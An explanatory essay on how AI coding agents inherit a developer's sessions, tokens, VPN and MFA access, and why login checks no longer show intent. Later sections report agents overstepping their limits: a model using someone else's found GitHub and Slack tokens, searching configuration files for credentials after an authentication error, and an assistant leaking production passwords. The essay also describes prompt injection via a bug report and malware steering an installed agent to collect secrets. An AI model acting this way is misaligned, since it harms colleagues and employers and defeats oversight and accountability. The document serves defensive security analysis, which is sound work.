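# AI agents that act under a developer's identity: workstation, VPN and multi-factor authentication

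## How a developer's login, device and network access normally work

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or calling services, to reach a goal that a person has set. Developers often run agents on their work laptops, in the account they are already logged in to, so the company's services receive the agent's requests under the developer's name. Whether a company should accept this depends on what the login was meant to check. One login opens several systems in turn, and each requires its own kind of proof and has its own time limit.

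Authentication checks that someone controls the account they claim, and authorization determines what that account, or a program working for it, may do. Companies put these checks at trust boundaries, the points in a system where requests need checking because the company trusts the two sides differently. The three that matter most to a developer are the laptop, the multi-factor login and the corporate network.

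The example developer and her company are fictional. On an ordinary morning she unlocks her laptop, logs in, connects to the network and opens the two services she uses most, code hosting and a cloud console.

### Unlocking the laptop

The company owns and manages the developer's laptop. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a managed device as one with software that lets IT staff discover, maintain and control it. To log in, the developer enters a PIN or scans a fingerprint, which the laptop typically checks itself, without contacting a company server. This opens a desktop under her operating-system account. Any program she starts there runs with that account's permissions unless something restricts it further, so it can generally read the files she can read. The desktop stays open until she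 or the idle timer locks the screen.

Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, entering a PIN to activate an authenticator must be a separate step from unlocking the computer or phone, even if both use the same PIN. Agencies may relax this rule for authenticators that they manage themselves and that lock after a short idle time.

Many companies add a device posture check. Software on the laptop reports, for example, whether the disk is encrypted, how recent the security updates are and whether the screen locks automatically. The login service or network gateway compares this report with company policy before granting access, and some products repeat the check during the day. The check helps establish that the laptop is a company device, but not that its owner is the one using it. For that, the company relies on the lock screen and the owner's habit of using it.

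### Logging in with multi-factor authentication

Next she opens a browser and goes to the company's identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and issues sessions and tokens to applications. She types a password and touches a small hardware key in the USB port. This is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires at least two kinds of proof. The password is something she knows, and the key is something she has. A fingerprint would be a third kind, something she is.

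*Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, sets out three levels of assurance for such logins. The rules address US federal systems, and a private company may set looser ones. At the middle level, NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* requires two distinct factors, to give high confidence that the person logging in controls the authenticators registered to the account (here the password and the key). The login therefore proves control of the password and the key, and the company infers from this that the right person is logging in.

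How good the inference is depends on the second factor:

- A one-time code comes from an app or device that combines a secret key with the current time or a counter. The login server does the same calculation and compares the results. Because the user types the code by hand, nothing ties it to the page she is typing into, and a fake login page can relay it to the real one.
- Some phone prompts show a code to compare with the one on the computer screen and then ask for approval. NIST no longer accepts this method, because users approve without comparing, sometimes only to stop a flood of prompts that an attacker has set off.
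- A hardware key that follows the WebAuthn standard selects its secret by the authenticated domain name of the site. A look-alike site has a different domain name, so it gets nothing that the real site would accept.

Touching the key serves a separate purpose, which NIST calls authentication intent. The user has to respond explicitly to each login request, so that malware on the laptop cannot easily use a plugged-in key without the owner knowing. Pressing a button or reinserting the key counts. A face scan does not always count, since the front camera may catch the owner's face while they are doing something else. NIST recommends a demonstration of intent at the middle level and requires it at the highest. This second boundary, which people have in mind when they say that an account "has MFA", is meant to show that the person was present and intended to log in.

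### The browser session

The identity provider starts a session, during which it accepts requests without asking for the proof again, so that the developer doesn't have to touch a security key for every page. NIST prefers sessions to constant prompts partly for security, because constantly prompted users find workarounds. Under NIST's definition, a session is between a service and the software the user is running, such as a browser.

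Right after login, the identity provider generates a random secret of at least 64 bits and passes it to the browser. The browser usually keeps it as a session cookie, a small piece of data that it sends to the site with every request. Until the session ends, the cookie stands in for the password and the key. NIST requires that such cookies be sent only over encrypted connections and to as few hostnames as practical, and recommends making them inaccessible to scripts on the page. Anyone who copies an ordinary cookie can still use it. Newer designs, such as device-bound session credentials, also require the browser to prove that it holds a cryptographic key.

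Two timeouts limit a session. The overall timeout runs from the last time the user logged in or reauthenticated, and the inactivity timeout runs from the last activity in the session. At the middle assurance level, NIST recommends at most 24 hours overall and one hour idle. At the highest level, it requires at most 12 hours overall and recommends at most 15 minutes idle. The example developer's browser session lasts 12 hours, which would satisfy the overall limit at either level.

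The same session also opens other applications, which is called single sign-on. When she visits the code-hosting site, the site redirects her browser to the identity provider, which finds the open session and sends back an assertion, a statement that she has authenticated. The site then starts its own session, and ending either session leaves the other open. If the site's session expires first, she may get back in without authenticating again, because the identity provider can issue a new assertion from its own session.

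Default login sessions can last a long time. In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, a browser's sign-on token expires after 24 hours without use, or after 90 days if it is persistent, and each use restarts the period. A company that wants its staff to log in more often has to set a separate sign-in frequency rule.

### Tokens for programs

Programs other than browsers, such as developers' command-line tools, mostly use access tokens instead of cookies. An access token is a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. OAuth is the common standard for issuing these tokens. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains the need for it with the example of a printing service that has to fetch a customer's photos from another website. Without OAuth, the customer would have to give the printing service her password, and the service could then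 reach everything in her account until she changed it. With OAuth, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service its own token.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft meant to replace the 2012 standard, keeps the same four roles: the person who owns the access, the program that requests it (the client), the authorization server that issues tokens, and the resource server that holds the data. For a command-line tool on the example developer's laptop, the usual sequence has four steps.

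1. The tool opens her browser at the authorization server, which in a company is often the identity provider.
2. The server authenticates her, may ask for her consent, and sends the browser back to the tool with a temporary authorization code.
3. The tool exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The tool attaches the token to each request, and the resource server validates it before answering.

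The tool never receives her password, and it doesn't need information about whether she used MFA. The company's policy applies mainly at the third step. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage of OAuth that the authorization server evaluates policy when it creates a token, and the resource server can then simply validate the token.

What a token can access depends on its scopes, which are short strings such as one for read-only access. The authorization server defines the scopes, and the resource server enforces them. A program is meant to hold fewer privileges than the person who authorized it, and the authorization server may grant less than the program requested. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The draft instead recommends sender-constrained tokens, which also require proof of a secret held by the party the token was issued to. OpenID Connect,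 a companion protocol, adds user authentication, which OAuth does not provide by itself.

Access tokens are supposed to be short-lived. By default, Microsoft's last for a random period between 60 and 90 minutes. They can last up to 28 hours if both the program and the service support a mechanism that revokes tokens almost immediately when, for instance, an administrator disables the account. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens without making the user log in again. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days for most kinds of program, and each use produces a new one. At an average of 75 minutes per access token, a tool used throughout an eight-hour day would renew its access token about six times, normally without the developer noticing.

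Under NIST's rules, services must not treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after she has left the application.

### Joining the company network

Some systems she needs, such as test databases and internal build servers, are not on the public internet. To reach them, she starts the VPN (virtual private network) client, a program that sets up an encrypted tunnel between the laptop and a gateway at the edge of the company's network. The gateway typically sends her to the identity provider to log in, and it may also look for a certificate on the laptop or run the posture check. If the login and any checks succeed, the gateway assigns the laptop an internal address and a set of routes.

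Once the VPN is connected, the laptop works much as if it were in the office. The tunnel usually serves the whole machine, so any program on it can send traffic through. The example developer's VPN reaches 600 internal hosts and stays up until she disconnects or the gateway ends the connection at a limit the company sets. The network boundary is meant to admit only employees, and some internal services rely on it so heavily that they require little or no further proof of identity.

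With zero trust access, an access service checks the user's identity and the state of the device for each application, then opens a path to that application alone. It makes these checks wherever the request comes from, because it doesn't treat network location as proof that a request can be trusted. Many companies use zero trust access alongside access based on network location.

### Code hosting and the cloud console

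By mid-morning she is working. In the browser, single sign-on has opened the code-hosting site and the cloud console, the web page from which she manages rented servers and storage. On the command line, the tool that downloads and uploads code presents a token that she created some weeks ago and stored on the laptop. The code-hosting service checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that it covers the repository (the project folder) in question. The cloud tool obtained its own token through the browser this morning. Her laptop now holds four kinds of access:

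| Access on the laptop | What it opens | Full lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Browser session | The identity provider and the web applications behind it | 12 hours |
| Cloud token | Cloud services, through command-line tools | 8 hours |
| Code-hosting token | 40 repositories | 90 days |
| VPN connection | 600 internal hosts | Until she or the gateway ends it |

If a developer logs in at 9 a.m., her cloud token expires at 5 p.m. and her browser session at 9 p.m. Her code-hosting token will still work the following week, even if she doesn't come to work.

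### Where the coding agent comes in

In the afternoon she hands a task to a coding agent, an AI agent that works on software. The task needs one repository and three internal hosts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes the general pattern, in which the agent takes in instructions, gathers further context from other resources, processes the results, may take an action and returns a response. The agent may query the AI model many times before it finishes.

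An AI agent on a developer's laptop works as a loop between two pieces of software, the agent program and the model. The agent program sends the model the developer's request and some of the project's files. The model returns text that specifies an action, such as a command to run the tests. The agent program runs that command on the laptop and sends the output back to the model, which returns the next action. The model usually runs on its maker's servers, but the commands run on the developer's laptop and, by default, under her operating-system account.

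How far the commands can reach depends on the settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex, the company's coding agent. The operating system enforces a sandbox, which by default limits changes to the project folder and turns off network access. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. Users can loosen both layers, and one option, which OpenAI advises against, removes them. The example developer's task involves internal hosts, so she has to allow at least some network access.

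An agent also reads text that its user did not write, such as documentation, bug reports, web pages and the output of other tools. The model receives this text alongside the developer's request and cannot reliably tell the two apart. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent wrongly follows text in a file, web page or tool output as an instruction. For example, a bug report might contain an instruction for automated assistants to copy a configuration file to an outside address. An agent may carry it out, though a human reader would find it odd and ignore it. OpenAI tells users to treat web results as untrusted even when they come from its own stored index of pages, which is less risky than live browsing.

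None of the morning's checks runs again when the agent starts. The laptop is still a managed device, the VPN is still up, and the cookie and the tokens remain valid. The checks were meant to establish that an employee was present, on a company laptop, and meant to log in. It is unclear what they establish when a program chooses the actions after the login. Standards bodies have not settled how to treat this case. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking what strong authentication for an agent would consist of, and how to tie an agent's identity to that of a human who approves its actions.

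## What an agent inherits from the developer, and which assumptions fail

The coding agent that the example developer starts in her terminal has no account of its own and doesn't need one. Inherited access is whatever the agent can reach because it runs inside her account, session or network connection. Nobody has to grant this access, so there is usually no record of it, and someone has to list what the agent can reach.

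### Taking the inventory

The inventory should record what a program can use from a terminal opened just as the developer opens one before starting the agent. Each entry should show what the item gives access to, how long it works, whether the task needs it, and whether a program can copy the secret or only use it. A copied secret may still work from another computer after the agent has stopped. The inventory should name secrets but omit their values, which could otherwise leak from it.

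*Environment variables* are named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep keys for outside services in them. An agent started from the terminal gets a copy of all these variables, and by default every command it runs does too.

Configuration files in the home directory and the project folder often hold passwords for databases and package registries. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post about weak identity practices in agent deployments, warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A search for exposed credentials should therefore also cover old logs and the terminal's command history.

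*Cloud command-line caches* are folders where cloud tools store a token after a browser login, so that later commands work without another login. An agent can read the token from the folder. It can also run the cloud tool, which attaches the token automatically, so the agent gets the developer's access without reading the token.

*The SSH agent*, `ssh-agent`, is an ordinary program with no AI in it. It holds private keys for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine from the command line. According to the OpenSSH manual page *ssh-agent*, other programs find it through an environment variable and send it login requests to sign. The keys never cross the network. By default, it holds a key with no time limit. Only the current user can open the connection to it, but the manual warns that another process of the same user can easily abuse it, and a coding agent is such a process.

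*The browser profile* is a folder with cookies, saved passwords and history. Browsers usually encrypt the cookies, but how well this protects them from other programs in the same account depends on the operating system. If the developer lets an agent control her everyday browser, the browser sends the cookies with each request, so the agent doesn't need to copy them.

*The keychain* is the operating system's encrypted store for passwords and tokens. Some systems ask the user before a new program reads an entry, while others let any program in the session read it once the store is unlocked. Even the stricter systems let the tool that saved an entry read it, and the agent can run that tool.

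*The VPN route* involves no secret at all, since the tunnel usually serves every program on the laptop.

The agent's own connectors also belong in the inventory. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, that an agent which has authenticated to an MCP server can use every tool the server offers, with no separate check for each one.

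A sandbox removes only some of the access an agent inherits from the developer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder but can read the entire computer, including the usual locations of cloud credentials and SSH keys. Anthropic notes in a later version of the page that the sandbox is off by default. It covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything.

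### The developer's access beside the task

Suppose the example developer logged in at 9 a.m. and starts the agent at 2 p.m., with network access on and not restricted to particular hosts.

| Access | What the agent can reach | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting token | 40 repositories, for the rest of the 90 days | 1 repository, for the afternoon |
| VPN connection | 600 internal hosts, while the tunnel is up | 3 internal hosts |
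| Cloud token | Whatever her cloud permissions allow, until 5 p.m. | Nothing |
| Browser session | The identity provider and the applications behind it, until 9 p.m. | Nothing |

The task doesn't need 39 of the 40 repositories or 597 of the 600 hosts. These counts don't measure the possible damage, since one of the 597 may run the customer database while the rest are idle test machines. It makes sense to rank the entries by the worst single action each allows. The browser session may then come first, because it can open applications that the developer hasn't visited that day.

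An agent that presents the developer's own tokens to a service also acts under her name, which is called impersonation. If the agent deletes a branch of the code, the service's log shows only the developer's name, just as if she had deleted it herself. NIST warns that running agents under local user accounts undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did something. Here, neither the company nor the developer can prove whether she or the agent deleted the branch.

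### Why MFA does not run again

The company's checks assume that a person is present and intends each action, that any actor on a trusted device can be trusted, that internal traffic comes from an employee, and that actions happen at human speed.

Sessions depend most directly on the first assumption. MFA runs only when a session starts. After that, the cookie serves as proof of the login, and an agent that uses the developer's browser sends a valid cookie. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, from an older edition of the guidelines, treats session hijacking as no less damaging than an authentication failure. The developer started the agent herself, so it hasn't hijacked the session, but as in a hijacking, the party sending the requests is not the one that logged in.

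The session's two timeouts are meant to make the user reauthenticate periodically, which NIST requires to confirm that the user is still there and hasn't, for example, walked away without logging out. But any activity in the session resets the inactivity timer, and the service can't easily distinguish an agent's requests from a person's. The table applies the limits in SP 800-63B-4, the authentication part of the guidelines, to a developer who logs in at 9 a.m. and leaves her desk at 2 p.m. with her laptop running. In this example, the company allows the longest times that NIST requires or recommends.

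| Assurance level | Overall limit | Inactivity limit | Session ends if nothing uses it after 2 p.m. | Session ends if an agent keeps using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 days | None required | After 30 days | After 30 days |
| Middle | 24 hours | 1 hour | 3 p.m. | 9 a.m. the next day |
| Highest | 12 hours | 15 minutes | 2:15 p.m. | 9 p.m. |

At the middle level, one request an hour is enough to extend the unattended session by 18 hours. If the session goes idle before it reaches the overall limit, the service may let the user back in with only a password or a fingerprint, provided the browser still has the session secret. At the highest level, reauthentication must meet the same requirements as the first login.

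NIST's *4. Authenticator Assurance Levels*, from the previous revision, required reauthentication at the middle level at least every 12 hours and after 30 minutes without activity. The current revision, which Temoshok and colleagues published in July 2025, requires an overall time limit but only recommends its length.

These session timeouts mostly don't apply to access tokens. A company can shorten every browser session without changing when the developer's 90-day code-hosting token expires.

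Phishing-resistant login doesn't change this. Under NIST's definition, phishing resistance protects only the login, and only against impostor sites. An agent that starts five hours later can use the cookie and tokens the real service has already issued, so it doesn't need an impostor site or an authentication secret.

The hardware key still offers some protection because someone has to touch it, so an agent can't complete a new login alone. OpenSSH's documentation says that `ssh-agent` also blocks one way around this. By default, it refuses to use a hardware key to sign anything that might be a website login. But the agent could still start a login, and the developer, who is used to such prompts, may touch the key. A simple key has no display to show her which program made the request.

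### Intent, device, network and speed

When a developer touches her security key, she shows only that she means to log in. As long as she typed the commands herself, the company could reasonably infer that she intended them. With an agent, she intends the task and the model picks the commands, perhaps dozens for one instruction. NIST describes the result as actions taken without the user's full understanding or consent. Asking her to approve every command would restore some of the link between her intent and the commands, but only until she starts approving them without reading.

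The posture check doesn't detect the change either, because everything it reports on stays the same after the agent starts. The laptop is as trustworthy as before, but a model that reads text from strangers now chooses the commands. Device trust can even lengthen the exposure. NIST lists whether a device is managed among the factors that determine session limits, so a company may allow longer sessions on its own laptops, and an agent running on one gets the longer session too.

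On the internal network, the agent's requests come from the laptop's internal address, so a service that relies on the network boundary for access control will answer them. But the text that prompted a request may have come from someone with no access to the network. If a member of the public files a bug report containing an instruction to query an internal host, and the agent follows it, that person has in effect sent the request without an account, a laptop or a VPN connection.

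An agent's speed matters because people have to notice a problem before they can stop it. NIST expects agents to far exceed people in speed and scale. If a network has 600 internal hosts, a curious employee trying one a minute would need ten hours to try them all. In that time, a colleague or an administrator responding to an alert might intervene. An agent trying one host a second would finish in ten minutes, so an administrator who read the alert an hour later would be too late to stop it.

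### The confused deputy

Computer security has had a name for part of this problem, the "confused deputy", since 1988. *The Confused Deputy*, by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, let users name a file for debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing records. When one user named the billing file for his debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

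The compiler's code was correct when it was written. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's permissions and its own, and no way to indicate which one a particular write relied on. He rejects having the compiler check file names, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files would keep growing. His remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had none for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

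A coding agent that obeys a malicious bug report fits much of this description. The person who wrote the report can't read the company's configuration files, but the agent can. The agent carries out the outsider's instruction with authority that every service checking it accepts as valid.

Hardy's compiler combined two authorities, but an agent on a laptop usually has just one, the developer's, and has all of it. That makes it closer to what Hardy calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse, where running a program gives it the user's whole authority. Unlike a Trojan horse, the agent isn't malicious when its maker ships it, but a stranger's text can turn it to a bad use partway through its work.

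The compiler did exactly what its code specified, so designers could fix the permission check around it, but a language model may misread whose instructions to follow. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a model only predicts the next piece of text, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He reasons from how the models work, not from measurements of how often attacks succeed, and he acknowledges that research on defences is active. Still, it seems right to plan for some successful attacks, because fixed limits on the agent's access are useful even if he is too pessimistic.

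Hardy's remedy then limits the damage without preventing the confusion. An agent with capabilities for one repository and three hosts might still follow the instructions in the bug report, and it could damage that repository, but it couldn't access the other 39 repositories.

David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the example developer's agent would lose access to the internal hosts, which it needs for the task, once it had read a public bug report. She would have to split the work between one process that reads the reports and another that works on the hosts, and carefully control what passes between them.

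NIST warns that an agent with broad access may delete an entire dataset while pursuing its user's goal in an unexpected way. This is not a confused deputy problem, because no outsider manipulates the agent, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent it.

### What the login standards assume

Drawing on about 80 sources, Otsuka and colleagues argue that the problem lies in assumptions built into the standards companies use for login and access, not only in loose settings. OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person consents while the request is under way and delegates once, to a single program that calls a single service. SAML, an older standard by which an identity provider vouches for a user to an application, assumes a bounded, interactive session tied to a browser cookie. But agents act long after anyone has consented, and may call a chain of services for a single task. Otsuka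 and colleagues rate OAuth as a partial fit for agents and SAML as a failure.

They argue that if a company applies OAuth to agents unchanged, it ends up either with impersonation, where the agent replays the user's token, or with broad, permanent keys. They cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing such connections. Only 21.9% of organizations in the survey treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for exact percentages, but it suggests that separate identities for agents are not yet the norm.

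Not all of this criticism applies to the example developer. OAuth already allows for programs that work while the user is away, which is the purpose of refresh tokens, so a delay between consent and action doesn't by itself break the standard. Chains of delegation are a harder problem. When one agent passes work to a second and the second to a third, Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorized the last step. They accept that OAuth handles a single delegation well, and the example developer has only one agent, which doesn't pass work to others. But her company hasn't used OAuth to delegate to the agent, which runs on tokens issued for her and her other tools.

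NIST argues in its post that existing standards, including OAuth, can already support many uses of agents, and that companies should build on them. Otsuka and colleagues instead want identity systems for agents designed from first principles. NIST has the better case for one agent inside one company, because the company controls the identity provider and most of the services. The case for new designs is stronger when agents from several organizations hand work to one another.

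The same report makes the more general point that authentication establishes who is making a request, not what that party will do next. This was always true of employees, but the company relied on the developer's judgment, her contract and her wish to keep her job, none of which binds a program.

### What scripts and malware could already do

A sceptical engineer will object that none of this is new. Build scripts, editor extensions, package installers and malware have run with developers' full access for decades, and any of them could have used every entry in the inventory last year. NIST largely agrees, describing many of these problems as ones that identity management has faced for decades.

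The objection is right about both access and speed. A ten-line script can contact 600 hosts in minutes and delete files beyond recovery, so Otsuka and colleagues are wrong to contrast agents with earlier scripts and bots on the grounds that agents take irreversible actions at machine speed. Token theft also doesn't become easier merely because an agent does it. A thief on another computer can't use a sender-constrained token, but any program on the laptop that can use the token's private key can use the token, whether it is an agent or a script.

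An AI agent chooses its actions as it runs, whereas the author of a script fixes its steps in advance, so a colleague can read the script and find out which repositories it opens. To abuse the developer's access through ordinary software, an attacker has to get code to run on her laptop or find a flaw in code that already runs there. Companies use malware scanners, signed software and package reviews to make that harder. With an agent, a paragraph of plain English in a bug report may be enough. It contains no code for a scanner to find, and the company has approved the program that acts on it. The agent also reads files and runs commands as part of its normal work, so a malicious command may not stand out.

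Agents also respond differently to a refusal. A script that gets a "permission denied" error normally stops or follows whatever fallback its author wrote. An agent may look for another way to finish the task. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain further privileges by exploiting a vulnerability or picking up an orphaned credential, one that nobody looks after any more. NIST's post gives no figures on how often this happens. If it happens at all, though, the forgotten entries in the inventory matter as much as the ones in daily use. For example, an old database password in a log file is a larger risk when an agent searches the same folders for anything that works than when only a thief would look for it.

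This makes it harder to apply least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For a script, a company can derive the permissions from the code. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for agents when nobody can fully predict the required actions at deployment. The developer in the example can't list the commands her agent will run, but she knows that the task involves one repository and three hosts, so her company can limit the agent's access to those.

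## How inherited access has been misused or leaked

In the documented cases, access was misused or leaked because a user gave an agent credentials meant for a person, an agent went further than its user intended, or an attacker steered an agent or used one to collect secrets. The right control depends on the cause. Training staff not to share passwords does not stop an agent from finding a password by itself, and making an agent more cautious helps little if malware can start it with its safeguards switched off.

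### The user hands over credentials

The most serious allegation is that an Accenture contractor connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal Claude Code account. WIRED reported this on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed sources, and *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report. The contractor reportedly gave the agent a login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, which gave it administrative access and let it get around the normal login controls. The agent ran for two months on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's internet-connected network for unclassified information. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds sensitive data that officials must review before release.

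The agent also needed the internet for its tasks. WIRED's sources say it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that NIST had flagged the site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* adds that there is no public evidence anyone exploited the flaw in this case. The reporting also has not established that anyone reached the Pentagon's classified networks.

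Accenture rejects the allegations. It told WIRED that an independent investigation had found them without merit and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations, but it did not say who had investigated. International Business Times UK points out that Accenture also left unclear whether it denies that the agent was connected and sent data, or denies only wrongdoing. The Defense Department does not comment on the status of its systems. WIRED's sources also say that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government. Contractors must report qualifying incidents within 72 hours, but nobody has publicly established that the rule applied here.

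Other outlets carried the story, including The Vanguard USA in *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, but they all draw on WIRED's report and don't confirm it independently. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of login credentials "confirmed", while the other three write that the agent "appears" to have sent them. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the sources are anonymous and the company disputes their account.

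If the account is right, two of the boundaries from the developer's morning failed. The login was supposed to show that an authorized person was present, but a program was able to log in for two months. It is unclear how the agent got past the normal controls, but it may have used a session or key that the contractor had already obtained, as the example developer's agent would. The network boundary failed because the agent could reach an internal system and the open internet at the same time, so it could send anything it read on the internal system out to the internet.

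The written rules, which depend on users to follow them, did not prevent any of this. The Vanguard USA quotes Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibits bypassing authentication systems without authorization. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026, but the reports don't date the two months closely enough to show whether the exclusion was already in force.

The harm could also outlast the connection. Matt Triner, who founded an IT consultancy, told WIRED that a network map could help an attacker find important systems and see how they connect. A company can't rearrange its network as easily as it can replace a leaked password. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, was more concerned about the code. Teams often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks, and he warned that malicious code could behave normally during testing on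 NIPRNet and differently once it reached a classified network. No one has reported that the agent wrote such code, but it committed its work on the contractor's behalf, so reviewers may not have known that a program had written it.

Developers also give agents credentials by writing them into files that the agents read. Many coding agents look in each project for an instructions file that sets out the project's rules. Radware's *The New .env* describes a search of public projects on GitHub, a code-hosting service, that found hundreds with a live password or access key in such a file. Anyone who opened one of these files could read the credentials, and some of the keys gave access to cloud databases containing real data.

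The configuration files for MCP connections have the same weakness. Over 24,000 secrets have leaked from them, according to an interview on the technology news site TFiR with an employee of GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting exposed secrets. Such totals can overstate the access at risk, because many leaked secrets no longer work. SC Media reports that GitGuardian examined about 80,000 secrets exposed through misconfigured GitLab and Docker servers and found that about 10,000 were valid. The share may be different for MCP files.

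### The agent oversteps without an attacker

NIST warned that an agent might find and use a credential that nobody looks after. This has happened at Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing from early 2026, describes two cases in which the model used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

In the first, an employee asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into shared code. The model had no GitHub login and could have asked the employee to authenticate. Instead, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token and used it, although it was aware that the token belonged to someone else. GitHub's record would therefore point to a colleague who had no part in the task, whereas the employee's own token would have left a record leading to the person who started it.

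In the second case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. On the computer it was running on, it found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and used it to ask an automated assistant a question in a public channel, posting from the user's account. The damage was probably slight, and someone had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that machine. But the user had not agreed to public messages in her name, and her colleagues had no obvious way to tell that she hadn't written this one.

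Plain-language warnings did not reliably stop the model either. In another case, it used an internal tool in an unsupported way, which required setting an environment variable whose name contained a warning that anyone using it for other than its intended purpose would be fired.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives further examples from an internal incident log. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The token stayed inside the company, but if it was a bearer token, anyone who could read that part of the cluster could use it. Another agent tried to run migrations, which change how a database is organized, against a production database. A third got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens to use.

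Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeagerness, in which the agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name on the cluster, although it could have been someone else's. Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness from honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared system for a test system.

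Clearer names and separate test systems can prevent mistakes, but they don't stop an overeager agent. The model that used someone else's GitHub token, for example, had already identified its owner. Anthropic also considers the possibility that a model pursues a goal of its own, but writes that it does not currently see this in practice.

How well instructions curb overeagerness depends on the setting, so a company cannot assume that written instructions will work for its own agents. Anthropic found that prompting reduced some of the behaviour in coding, and it changed Claude Code accordingly. But in tests where Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface and the task was impossible as set, the model often used workarounds that nobody had approved, even when its instructions discouraged them. It was worse than its predecessor at stopping when it could not do the task as asked, though slightly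 less likely to use obviously unwanted shortcuts, such as taking credentials to get past a login page.

Anthropic's cases come from a company that builds agents and whose staff use early versions of them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports two cases that NordLayer found at other workplaces with its monitoring product, AI Scout. NordLayer has a commercial interest in making unmonitored agents look dangerous, and outsiders can't check the details because the article does not name the two employers. Still, the events are plausible and undramatic.

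In one case, a quality assurance engineer had a coding assistant review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to get a GitLab token from a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, sending its contents to an outside AI service each time. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it printed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more credentials. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

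No one in this account intended to send passwords anywhere. Most agents disclose a secret to an outside company when they read it, because the model usually runs on its maker's servers. The severity depends on what the AI provider keeps and who can see it. TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords, but the employer had lost control over where copies of its production passwords were. The assistant needed one token, and a file containing only that token would have prevented most of the exposure.

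The other NordLayer case is harder to blame on the agent. An employee wanted information from Confluence, a documentation platform, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether creating an API token, a key for programs, would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The assistant made the workaround easier, but the idea came from the employee, who may only have wanted to save time. This case therefore resembles the contractor's more than the one involving the borrowed GitHub token.

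A company that responds by tightening the official connection may drive more employees to work around it the same way. TechRadar's article recommends approved routes as well as restrictions, which seems right when employees are already allowed to read the pages. If the company had a reason to keep the pages from an AI service, it would have to stop employees from creating such tokens freely.

### An attacker steers the agent or collects its credentials

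In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a package that developers use to build software. The malicious version contained a program called telemetry.js, which looked for credentials on developers' computers. According to Docker, the program looked for an AI coding agent that was already installed and logged in, and used that agent to search for secrets. Docker says this was new, because credential-stealing malware usually brings its own scanner and a fixed list of places where secrets tend to be.

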